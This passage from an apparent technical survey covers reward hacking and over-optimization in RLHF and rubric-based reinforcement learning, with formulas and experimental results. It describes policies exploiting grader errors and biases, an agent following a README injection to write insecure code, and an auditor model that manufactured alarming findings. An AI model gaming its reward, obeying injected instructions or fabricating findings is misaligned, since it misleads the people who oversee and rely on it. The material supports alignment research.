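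Chen and colleagues come closer than most to this standard. They trained their defence on injections from one search method, using a modified preference loss whose reference is the undefended model's behaviour on clean inputs. They then tested it with two other search methods and with an attacker model that they trained separately against each defended model. Attack success rates on Llama 3.1 8B were 12.3, 12.2 and 7.0 percent, compared with 85 to 95 percent for the earlier defence. An attack counted as a success only if all nine votes from three judge models agreed, and this rule matched the researchers' own labels on all 1,024 responses they checked.

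Those figures show robustness to several strong attacks with at most 800 attempts, but they don't establish robustness to every attack. The researchers found that many of the attacks that still worked on a larger model with the same defence presented the unauthorized action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one case, the agent read in a project's README file that the tests would pass only if it also wrote and ran a piece of insecure code, and it did so while completing the repair the user had asked for.

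## Learned reward models and over-optimization

A flawed surrogate can also fail when nobody is attacking the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model, the reward model, to score a chatbot's answers the way people would, because no formula defines a good answer. They then train the chatbot to get high scores. Like an attack, this training searches for whatever scores well, and some high-scoring answers are not good.

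### From human values to a score

RLHF replaces the intended goal with something easier to handle at each of four steps.

| What developers want | What they use instead | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that serve people's values | Which of two answers a rater says is better | Raters can prefer an answer that only looks right |
| Everyone's preferences between all answers | A finite set of comparisons | Most possible answers never appear, and raters disagree |
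| A prediction of those preferences | One score per answer from a fitted model | The score may depend on incidental features such as length |
| A chatbot whose answers people prefer | A chatbot with a high average score | Training favours answers that the model overrates |

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this chain as lossy compression because very different answers, such as a valid proof and a fabricated argument, can get the same score.

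The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952. It assumes that the probability of a rater preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores $r$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

If three quarters of raters prefer the first answer, its score should be about 1.1 higher. Developers fit the reward model by minimizing the average negative log-probability of the choices that raters made, where $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ the other one:

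$$L_{\mathrm{BT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)\big]$$

This loss is two-class cross-entropy applied to the difference in scores, so it is consistent for predicting which answer raters will choose, as long as one score per answer can represent their preferences. A single score often can't do this. If half of raters strongly prefer short answers and the other half strongly prefer long ones, short and long answers get equal scores, although no rater is indifferent. Such disagreement is common. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement between annotators at 60 to 75 percent.

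The loss also leaves part of the score undetermined. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues point out in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change the loss, so a score of 3 on one prompt and 2 on another can't be used to tell which answer is better.

### Optimizing the score under a KL budget

Researchers call the chatbot in training the policy. A reward model is most reliable on answers like those the raters compared, which usually come from a model similar to the starting policy $\pi_0$. Developers therefore hold the new policy $\pi$ to a KL budget $K$:

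$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(x, y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid x))\big] \le K$$

The fitted score, or proxy reward, is $\hat r$. In practice, most developers don't set a hard limit on the divergence but subtract $\beta$ times its value from the reward. The policy that maximizes this penalized reward multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to $e^{\hat r / \beta}$. At $\beta = 0.5$, if one answer scores a point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 7.4. Developers approach this optimum with policy gradient methods, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), which updates the policy in small steps.

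Best-of-n is a simpler method that doesn't train the policy. The starting model writes $n$ answers, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The resulting KL divergence from the starting model is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000.

### A case small enough to calculate

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses a model with only five possible outputs, so the effect of optimization can be calculated exactly.

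| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| D | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| E | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The proxy scores are nearly correct for A, B and C, which make up 96 percent of the starting model's outputs. They are far too high for D and E, which are rare. The next table gives the averages under best-of-n, calculated from these numbers.

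| Samples | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | Likeliest output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | A |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | C |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 | D |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | E |

With eight samples, the best candidate is usually C, and the proxy correctly scores it above A and B. With a hundred, the samples nearly always include D or E, and one of these is selected. From that point on, the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls, which is over-optimization. Similarly, as the KL penalty on a policy weakens, the policy's true reward rises to about 0.67 and then drops to 0.40 at the weakest penalty Wahi considers.

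Whether the true reward rises at first depends on where the proxy's errors are. Wahi's second proxy overrates A, the most common output, so optimization lowers the true reward from the start. No KL budget above zero helps in that case, because KL divergence measures how far a policy moves, not whether it moves towards the proxy's errors. In another of Wahi's examples, the proxy reward exceeds the true reward by 0.40 for a policy with a divergence of only 0.013, but by 0.15 for a policy with a divergence of 0.280.

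### The first measurements in language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurements of this effect in language models. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the reference instead of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They set aside a tenth of these for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and used the reference reward only to check the result.

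Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that these curves fitted the reference reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and between reward models. (This $\beta$ is not the KL penalty.) The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha / (2\beta)$ and returns to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

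Larger reward models reached higher peaks and over-optimized less, and the constants changed smoothly with size. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference. A larger policy gained less from optimization because its answers started out better, but its reference reward peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller policy's.

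One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The highest-scoring of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a reference reward of 0.48. The highest-scoring of 100 described a tornado and had a reference reward of −0.34. The highest-scoring of 30,000 was a pothole, with a reference reward of 0.55. That is higher than the sponge's, so the reference model evidently scores riddles imperfectly too.

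Random errors can't explain the decline. If the proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, then a fixed share of any increase in the proxy reward is real:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

With equal variances, half of the increase in the proxy is real however far optimization goes, so the true reward would rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

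Their set-up leaves out the first step of the chain, from what people want to what they say they prefer. They mention a robot hand from an earlier experiment that was trained on human feedback and learned to look as if it was grasping a ball without actually grasping it. Their set-up would not reveal a failure like that, because the same reference model supplies both the labels and the final check.

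### How much a given number of comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

They derive it from a simplified model in which every possible response has an independent true reward, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. The policy sees the results of $M$ comparisons and picks a relevant response. Its average gain $\Delta$ over the starting policy is then at most

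$$\Delta \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The proof bounds the gain in two ways, the first of which uses only the KL budget. The starting policy's choice is unrelated to the true rewards, so the rewards of its responses follow the bell curve. Very high rewards are then so rare that making them common requires a large divergence, and a budget of $K$ can raise the average reward by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This matches the early part of the best-of-n curves that Gao and colleagues measured, where the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{K}$.

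The second uses only the data. A set of $M$ comparisons includes at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons give no information about responses they don't include, so choosing such a response gains nothing on average. At best, the policy picks the highest of about $2pM$ random draws, and the expected value of that maximum grows only as $\sqrt{\log(2pM)}$.

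Suppose $p = 1$ and the KL budget is large enough not to affect the bound. With 300,000 comparisons, the bound is $\sqrt{2 \log 600{,}001}$, or 5.16 standard deviations. With 3 million, it is 5.59, so ten times the data raises the bound by about 8 percent. It also justifies increasing the KL budget by only about 2.3 nats, the natural logarithm of ten.

Aouad and colleagues also show that the bound is nearly tight. If the comparisons cover every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, the policy can rank those responses and choose the best relevant one. For large budgets and datasets, the gain is within a factor of about $\sqrt 2$ of the bound. However, this construction uses the best possible score for the available data. Optimizing that score further never lowers the expected true reward, so the theory explains why gains level off but not why they fall.

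To test the formula, they used a reference model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A 4-billion-parameter chatbot wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300 pairs per prompt to compare. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these pairs and recorded the highest reference reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples on 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, the fit to $\sqrt{\log M}$ had an $R^2$ of 0.992 (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.803 for $\sqrt M$ and 0.571 for $M$.

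This clearly rules out steady returns to more data but is weaker evidence for the exact formula. A fit to $\log M$, without the square root, had an $R^2$ of 0.990. The two fits were statistically indistinguishable for the smallest proxy, although $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit better for the larger ones when the labels had no noise. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the reference model's ranking, the $R^2$ was about 0.95 to 0.96.

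The fit also tests only the shape of the curve, not the numbers in the bound. With 8,192 samples, the KL divergence is at most 8.0. At $p = 1$, the budget would be the tighter limit for any dataset above about 1,500 comparisons, and the bound would stop rising long before 300,000. The steady growth in the experiment is compatible with the bound if $p$ is below about 0.5 percent, but nobody has measured $p$. The researchers also added data by adding prompts, so the results don't separate the value of more comparisons from that of more varied ones. They have not tested the formula with human raters or by training a policy.

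### Why accuracy on held-out comparisons is a weak guide

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score. Suppose a reward model scores every answer correctly except one kind of nonsense, which it gives the top score. If the policy writes this nonsense once in 10,000 attempts, about one random pair in 5,000 includes it, so the model's accuracy is 99.98 percent. But best-of-n sampling returns the nonsense 63 percent of the time with 10,000 samples and more than 99 percent of the time with 50,000.

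Researchers call this an error-regret mismatch. The error is the reward model's average mistake on ordinary answers, and the regret is how far the optimized policy falls short of a better one. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that the mismatch limits every method that relies on the reward model. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the mean squared error on the starting policy's answers. Let $C$ measure how much likelier the better policy makes its answers than the starting policy did, averaged over the better policy's answers. For any method and any $C$ of at least 16 (up to the largest value possible), there is a case where

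$$\text{regret} \ge \tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

The nonsense example has a mean squared error of 0.0001 if scores run from 0 to 1. With that error and a starting policy that writes a good answer once in 10,000 attempts, the regret can be at least 0.25. A real reward model may do much better than this worst case, but a low average error can't rule it out.

Eisenstein and colleagues found a milder form of the problem in practice. They trained 25 reward models of the same size on the same human comparisons of summaries, changing only the random seeds. The models' accuracies were nearly identical. For one size, they averaged 69.3 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of the same 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. Training a policy against one of the models increased the disagreement.

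Studies disagree on whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the final policy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), eight strong reward models had benchmark scores from 55.5 to 68.5, but the policies trained on them with PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The best policy came from the reward model with the lowest benchmark score. By contrast, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that accuracy on human preference data predicted people's ratings of the trained chatbots better than any other measure tested. It also found that a reward model's lower-bound score may be a better guide than its average, since training can exploit a weakness in any one domain. Accuracy is probably a reasonable guide when optimization is mild, but less reliable as optimization gets stronger.

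### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A reward model can also be too uninformative to learn from. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied reward variance, which is how much the scores vary across the answers that the policy currently gives to a prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\hat r(x, y)\big]$$

A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores. A model that gives three likely answers 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 may rank them perfectly, but policy gradient gets almost no signal from such small differences. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the variance of the reward. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold.

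They tested this on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, again with a reference model in place of people and all rewards on the same scale. One reward model was the reference with its scores squeezed together but kept in the right order, which gave a variance of 0.11. The ordinary reward models ranked only 59 to 66 percent of the policy's own answers correctly but had variances of 0.31 to 0.63, and training with them raised the reference reward faster. In the first couple of epochs, an ordinary reward model also worked better than the unaltered reference.

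After one epoch, the gain in reference reward correlated at 0.83 with variance, 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy, and −0.40 with accuracy alone. The negative correlation is partly an artefact of including the squeezed model, and the comparison covers only a handful of reward models. Accuracy also matters more later in training. When training with an ordinary reward model continued for long enough, the reference reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

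Low variance is an optimization gap, since the squeezed model ranks answers exactly right. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so low variance doesn't affect it, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. Variance also depends on the policy. A reward model that separates one chatbot's answers well may give nearly equal scores to another's. In further tests with several policies and public reward models, no reward model was best for every policy.

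### What KL limits achieve

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect on the reference reward as stopping training earlier. The penalty kept the policy from moving further, but at any given divergence the reference reward was no higher than without it. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Coste and colleagues deliberately mislabelled a quarter of their comparisons to imitate human disagreement. In their experiments, a penalty alone prevented over-optimization only when it was so strong that it significantly reduced the final reference reward.

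Whether a KL penalty can work depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit if the errors and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward is unbounded. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the base policy and no gain in true reward.

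For example, suppose the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^2$. Errors above a million then occur once in a trillion answers. A policy that produces them once in 100,000 answers raises its average proxy reward by at least 10, with a divergence of only about 0.00015. If the proxy reward followed a bell curve, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.017 standard deviations.

This result is more general than the one heavy-tailed case in Majka and El-Mhamdi, but it proves only that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, which mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores and found that using the best one in 1 percent of answers would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a divergence of 13. The assumption of independence is less plausible, since errors about length,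 for instance, depend on the answer. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty can't be the only reason RLHF works as well as it does.

### Ensembles and pessimism

An ensemble is a group of reward models, typically trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. Researchers hope the models will make different mistakes. Coste and colleagues combined five models' scores $\hat r_1, \dots, \hat r_5$ by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance.

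Suppose one answer gets scores of 6, 0, 0, 0 and 0 from five reward models, and another gets 1 from every model. The first answer has the higher mean (1.2 against 1), but it probably exploits a flaw in one model. The second ranks higher by the minimum (1 against 0) and also under the variance penalty, which at $\lambda = 0.5$ gives the first answer −1.7 and the second 1.

With best-of-n, these ensembles raised the final reference reward over a single reward model by up to about 30 percent when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75 percent when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Taking the minimum score or penalizing variance showed no over-optimization with up to 12,500 samples. Under PPO, both methods still needed a KL penalty, but a penalty of 0.01 was enough and caused no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed 0.2.

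Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results with real human comparisons. When a single reward model picked the best of n summaries, its pick beat the starting policy's summary 85.3 percent of the time, as scored by a larger reward model. An ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed raised this to 87.3 percent, and one whose members also differed in pretraining seed raised it to 90 percent. The second kind takes far more compute, because each member must be pretrained separately.

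Neither kind of ensemble removed errors that all its members shared. After the chatbot was trained with an ensemble on helpfulness comparisons, about half of its answers were in list form, compared with about 8 percent of the answers in the comparison data. Summaries doubled in length, although raters had only slightly preferred longer ones. In each case, every member had learned the same mild preference and optimization exaggerated it, so the members' scores didn't disagree enough to signal a problem. Coste and colleagues gave their ensembles an easier test, because their labels came from another reward model with random errors added, and such errors tend to average out.

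Taking an ensemble's minimum is one form of pessimism, which means giving uncertain answers lower scores. Huang and colleagues instead limit the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster than the KL divergence when a rare answer becomes much more common. When the dangerous reply in the earlier example goes from one in a million to one in a thousand, the chi-squared divergence is about 1.0, compared with 0.006 for the KL divergence. They proved that their method reaches the best possible regret in their setting, up to constant factors, and does not get worse with more samples, whereas best-of-n eventually does. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) presents another variant that provably avoids over-optimization, but notes that it may be too cautious in practice.

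*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) penalizes individual answers. Yu, Wu and Block train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers, then subtract a multiple of the network's prediction error from each answer's score. The error is large for unusual answers, where the reward model is least reliable. The table gives the share of correct answers under best-of-n for a 3-billion-parameter chatbot, first at the best number of samples and then at 512. They train the small network only on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

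| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K and about half of it on BigBench-Hard, but less than a quarter on MATH-500. On the two harder tests, choosing the most typical answer without the reward model worked better than combining typicality with the reward model's score. Much of the penalty's benefit on those tests may therefore come from counteracting the scores of a poor reward model, and the penalty might help less with a better one.

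The weight given to the penalty also affects accuracy. In a separate comparison on GSM8K, accuracy at 512 samples was 72.5 percent with a weight of 0.2 and 81.0 percent with 0.8. Choosing the weight well requires some answers whose true quality is known, and these are easy to get for maths problems but much harder to get for a goal such as kindness.

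## Rewards from language-model graders and rubrics

A reward model gives each answer a single score, which doesn't show what the answer did well or badly. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a language model (the grader) instead checks each answer against a written list of criteria (the rubric). Developers use this method for tasks without an answer key, such as giving medical advice. Early versions applied one fixed set of principles to every prompt, but *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes many newer methods that create a separate rubric for each prompt.

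### From criteria to a policy update

At each training step, the policy generates several answers to a prompt. The grader gives each answer a yes/no verdict on every criterion, and a formula turns the verdicts into a score between 0 and 1. A policy update, usually GRPO, then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is positive for something the answer should contain and negative for something it shouldn't. If $g_k$ is 1 when the grader finds that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise, the score is

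$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Suppose a parent asks how to treat a child's fever. The rubric has four weighted criteria: giving a dose based on body weight (5), listing the warning signs that call for a doctor (3), using clear language (2) and recommending aspirin (−10), which can be dangerous for children. A clear answer that gives the dose without listing the warning signs or mentioning aspirin scores $(5 + 2 + 10)/20 = 0.85$. If the answer adds "see a doctor if you are worried" and the grader wrongly accepts this as a list of warning signs, the score rises to 1.

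GRPO can turn one such mistake into a strong training signal. If three answers score 0.85 and a fourth scores 1 because of the grader's mistake, the fourth gets a signal of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. The policy then learns only the grader's mistake from that prompt.

### Measuring how training exploits the grader

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of a policy's progress comes from mistakes like this. They used 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, which costs substantially more to run. The setup was otherwise identical.

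A panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) provided reference grades for the same answers, using the same rubrics. The panel played no part in training. On answers from the untrained chatbot, the strong grader agreed with the panel's majority on 92 percent of verdicts in both medicine and science. The weak grader agreed on 83 percent in medicine and 76 percent in science, and it mostly erred by giving credit that the panel did not.

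The exploitation rate is the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects. Let $N_k$ be 1 if the grader credits criterion $k$ now but did not 25 training steps earlier, and let $J_k$ be 1 if all three panel members reject it. Over all criteria in the test prompts,

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

For example, if the new credits have a total weight of 40 and the panel unanimously rejects credits worth 26, the rate is 65 percent.

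| Subject | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Under the weak grader, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off, much as in the over-optimization curves for learned reward models. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in medicine, so using a larger policy did not avoid the problem.

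The exploitation rate is a ratio, so it can also rise because genuine improvements become rarer while false credits stay constant. Either way, a growing share of the credits newly given in training is false. Mahmoud and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because a credit counts as false only if the whole panel agrees that it is. This assumes that the panel is never unanimously wrong, but its members matched human experts about as well as experts match each other, so some unanimous mistakes are likely.

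GPT-5.4 described the reason for each of 53,447 false credits, and the researchers grouped these descriptions into three kinds. The examples below use the same fever question.

| Kind of error | Example criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for a compound criterion | Gives the dose and the daily maximum | Gives only the dose | 36.0% |
| Treating something implied as stated | Says that fever in a newborn is an emergency | Says that newborns need extra care | 34.6% |
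| Matching too loosely | Names ibuprofen as an alternative | Discusses painkillers in general | 29.4% |

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. This suggests that graders share weak points when checking rubrics, although one model described all the failures, which may have made them look more alike than they were.

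### When the rubric leaves something out

False credit is a measurement gap, which a better grader reduces. The rubric may also omit things that matter, which is a specification gap. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare answers from before and after training, with and without the rubric. In the medical run with the strong grader, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent without it.

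The panel also rated five qualities from 1 to 7 without the rubric. Only completeness improved.

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

Training with the strong grader still did less damage than training with the weak one. In a comparison of all four runs, overall quality fell by 0.95 points with the strong grader and 2.26 with the weak one in medicine, and by 0.31 and 1.65 points in science. Even in science, the model trained with the strong grader won only 37.6 percent of the comparisons made without a rubric.

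This is probably because writing down what an answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could go wrong. In a sample of 500 rubrics, criteria that reward the presence of something had 90.2 percent of the weight, while criteria that check whether claims are true or that forbid something had only 8.6 percent. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of the other criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Answers also became much longer and contained more false claims. This is a correlation, and retraining with different weights would be a more direct test.

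Rubric scores from an outside benchmark can hide the same problem. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong grader kept improving to the end. But 76 percent of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics also goes to presence criteria, and the panel again preferred the original model's answers when judging without a rubric. A rising HealthBench score is therefore good evidence against grader error but weak evidence that the answers are better overall.

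The comparison without a rubric is itself a surrogate. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against human experts only on individual criteria, so the study doesn't show whether doctors or patients would also prefer the original answers. They might value completeness more than the panel does. But the decline in factual correctness is harder to dismiss as a matter of taste if the added claims are false, as the panel found.

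### A stopping signal without the panel

Calling three frontier models for every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. The paper therefore proposes a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. The policy writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in view. The researchers then measure how likely the policy finds those answers with and without the rubric:

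$$\Delta = \text{average}\big[\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token of an answer. If it is −0.50 with the rubric and −0.62 without, the gap is −0.12. A gap near zero means that the policy already writes without the rubric much as it would with it. The negative of the gap estimates the KL divergence per token between the policy's output distributions with and without the rubric.

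Within each of the four runs, this gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. Two curves that both rise and then flatten will often correlate strongly, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training grader's score peaked at or near the end, so with the weak grader, a developer watching only that score would have had no reason to stop early.

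The gap doesn't measure what the rubric leaves out, because it compares the policy with the policy's own attempt to follow the rubric. Under the strong grader in medicine, the gap kept closing until the end of training, although the panel preferred the original model when judging without the rubric.

### Graders with a known bias

In ordinary training, a grader has many biases at once, and the true quality of an answer is unknown. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added known biases to a grader's score:

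$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\, b$$

The bonus $b$ is 1 if the answer has a chosen irrelevant feature and 0 otherwise. The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, a particular format and praise of the answer itself. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health questions, with a bias toward one feature at a time.

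The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. It did not learn to exploit blessings in the instruction data or the special format in the health data, perhaps because it rarely produced them there. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478. It began earlier when the feature was more common among good answers than among bad ones in the first 60 steps. This order held exactly within each dataset, but each had only three runs in which the policy learned to exploit the bias.

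Training with the grader that rewarded self-praise also lowered the model's score on an instruction-following benchmark from 31.7 percent to 23.7 percent, while training with the clean grader raised it to 33.3 percent. But on the health questions, two of the three models that exploited a biased grader still scored slightly higher than the untrained model. The 0.5 bonus is explicit and large, so biases in real graders may take longer to find. The experiment recorded the clean score and the bias separately, so it does show that a biased grader can cause the divergence on its own.

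### Changing the reward during training

A policy can exploit a fixed rubric with a trick that works at every training step, especially if many rubrics contain the same generic criterion, such as "well-organized". *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) randomly removes 30 or 50 percent of a rubric's criteria at each step, always keeping at least three. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. Grading takes the same amount of compute as before.

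They trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters using GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and tested them on other medical and science benchmarks using a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table gives the stronger judge's scores in percent. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Model and subject | Peak, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropout | Late, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
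| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout raised late scores by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science, but it only slowed the decline. In every row, ordinary training scored higher at its peak than dropout training did late in training. The stronger judge costs about 20 times as much as the grader, but a developer who can afford to run it at each checkpoint would gain more by stopping early than by using dropout. Dropout is more useful when nobody can tell where the peak is.

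Averaged over the random choices of which criteria to drop, dropout leaves the direction of the training signal unchanged before GRPO standardizes it. It mainly adds noise to the signal for answers whose scores depend on one criterion. It can't catch an answer that fools the grader on every criterion, because that answer still gets full marks on any subset, and it can't add a criterion that nobody wrote. Near-duplicate criteria also weaken dropout, since at a rate of 50 percent it removes both copies only a quarter of the time. A variant called Block Dropout removes similar criteria together, which raised the stronger judge's scores further.

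A grader can also compare answers instead of scoring them one at a time. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. When a judge scored each investigation separately, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. Comparing pairs of investigations worked better, but the researchers also had to include harmless target models in training to keep false alarms rare.

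Developers can also add a monitor that detects exploits and penalizes them. This creates another surrogate, because the policy can learn exploits that the monitor misses. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) instead direct the updates from detected exploits into a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training (*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*). In their experiments, this also removed some exploits that the monitor had missed, but they tested only small models and simple monitors.

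### Models that follow the grader

A policy can exploit a grader without having any concept of one, by picking up habits that score well. A reward-seeking model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The two are hard to tell apart while the grader rewards what developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguishes them by changing the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards. The study concerns automated graders for coding tasks, not rubrics in particular.

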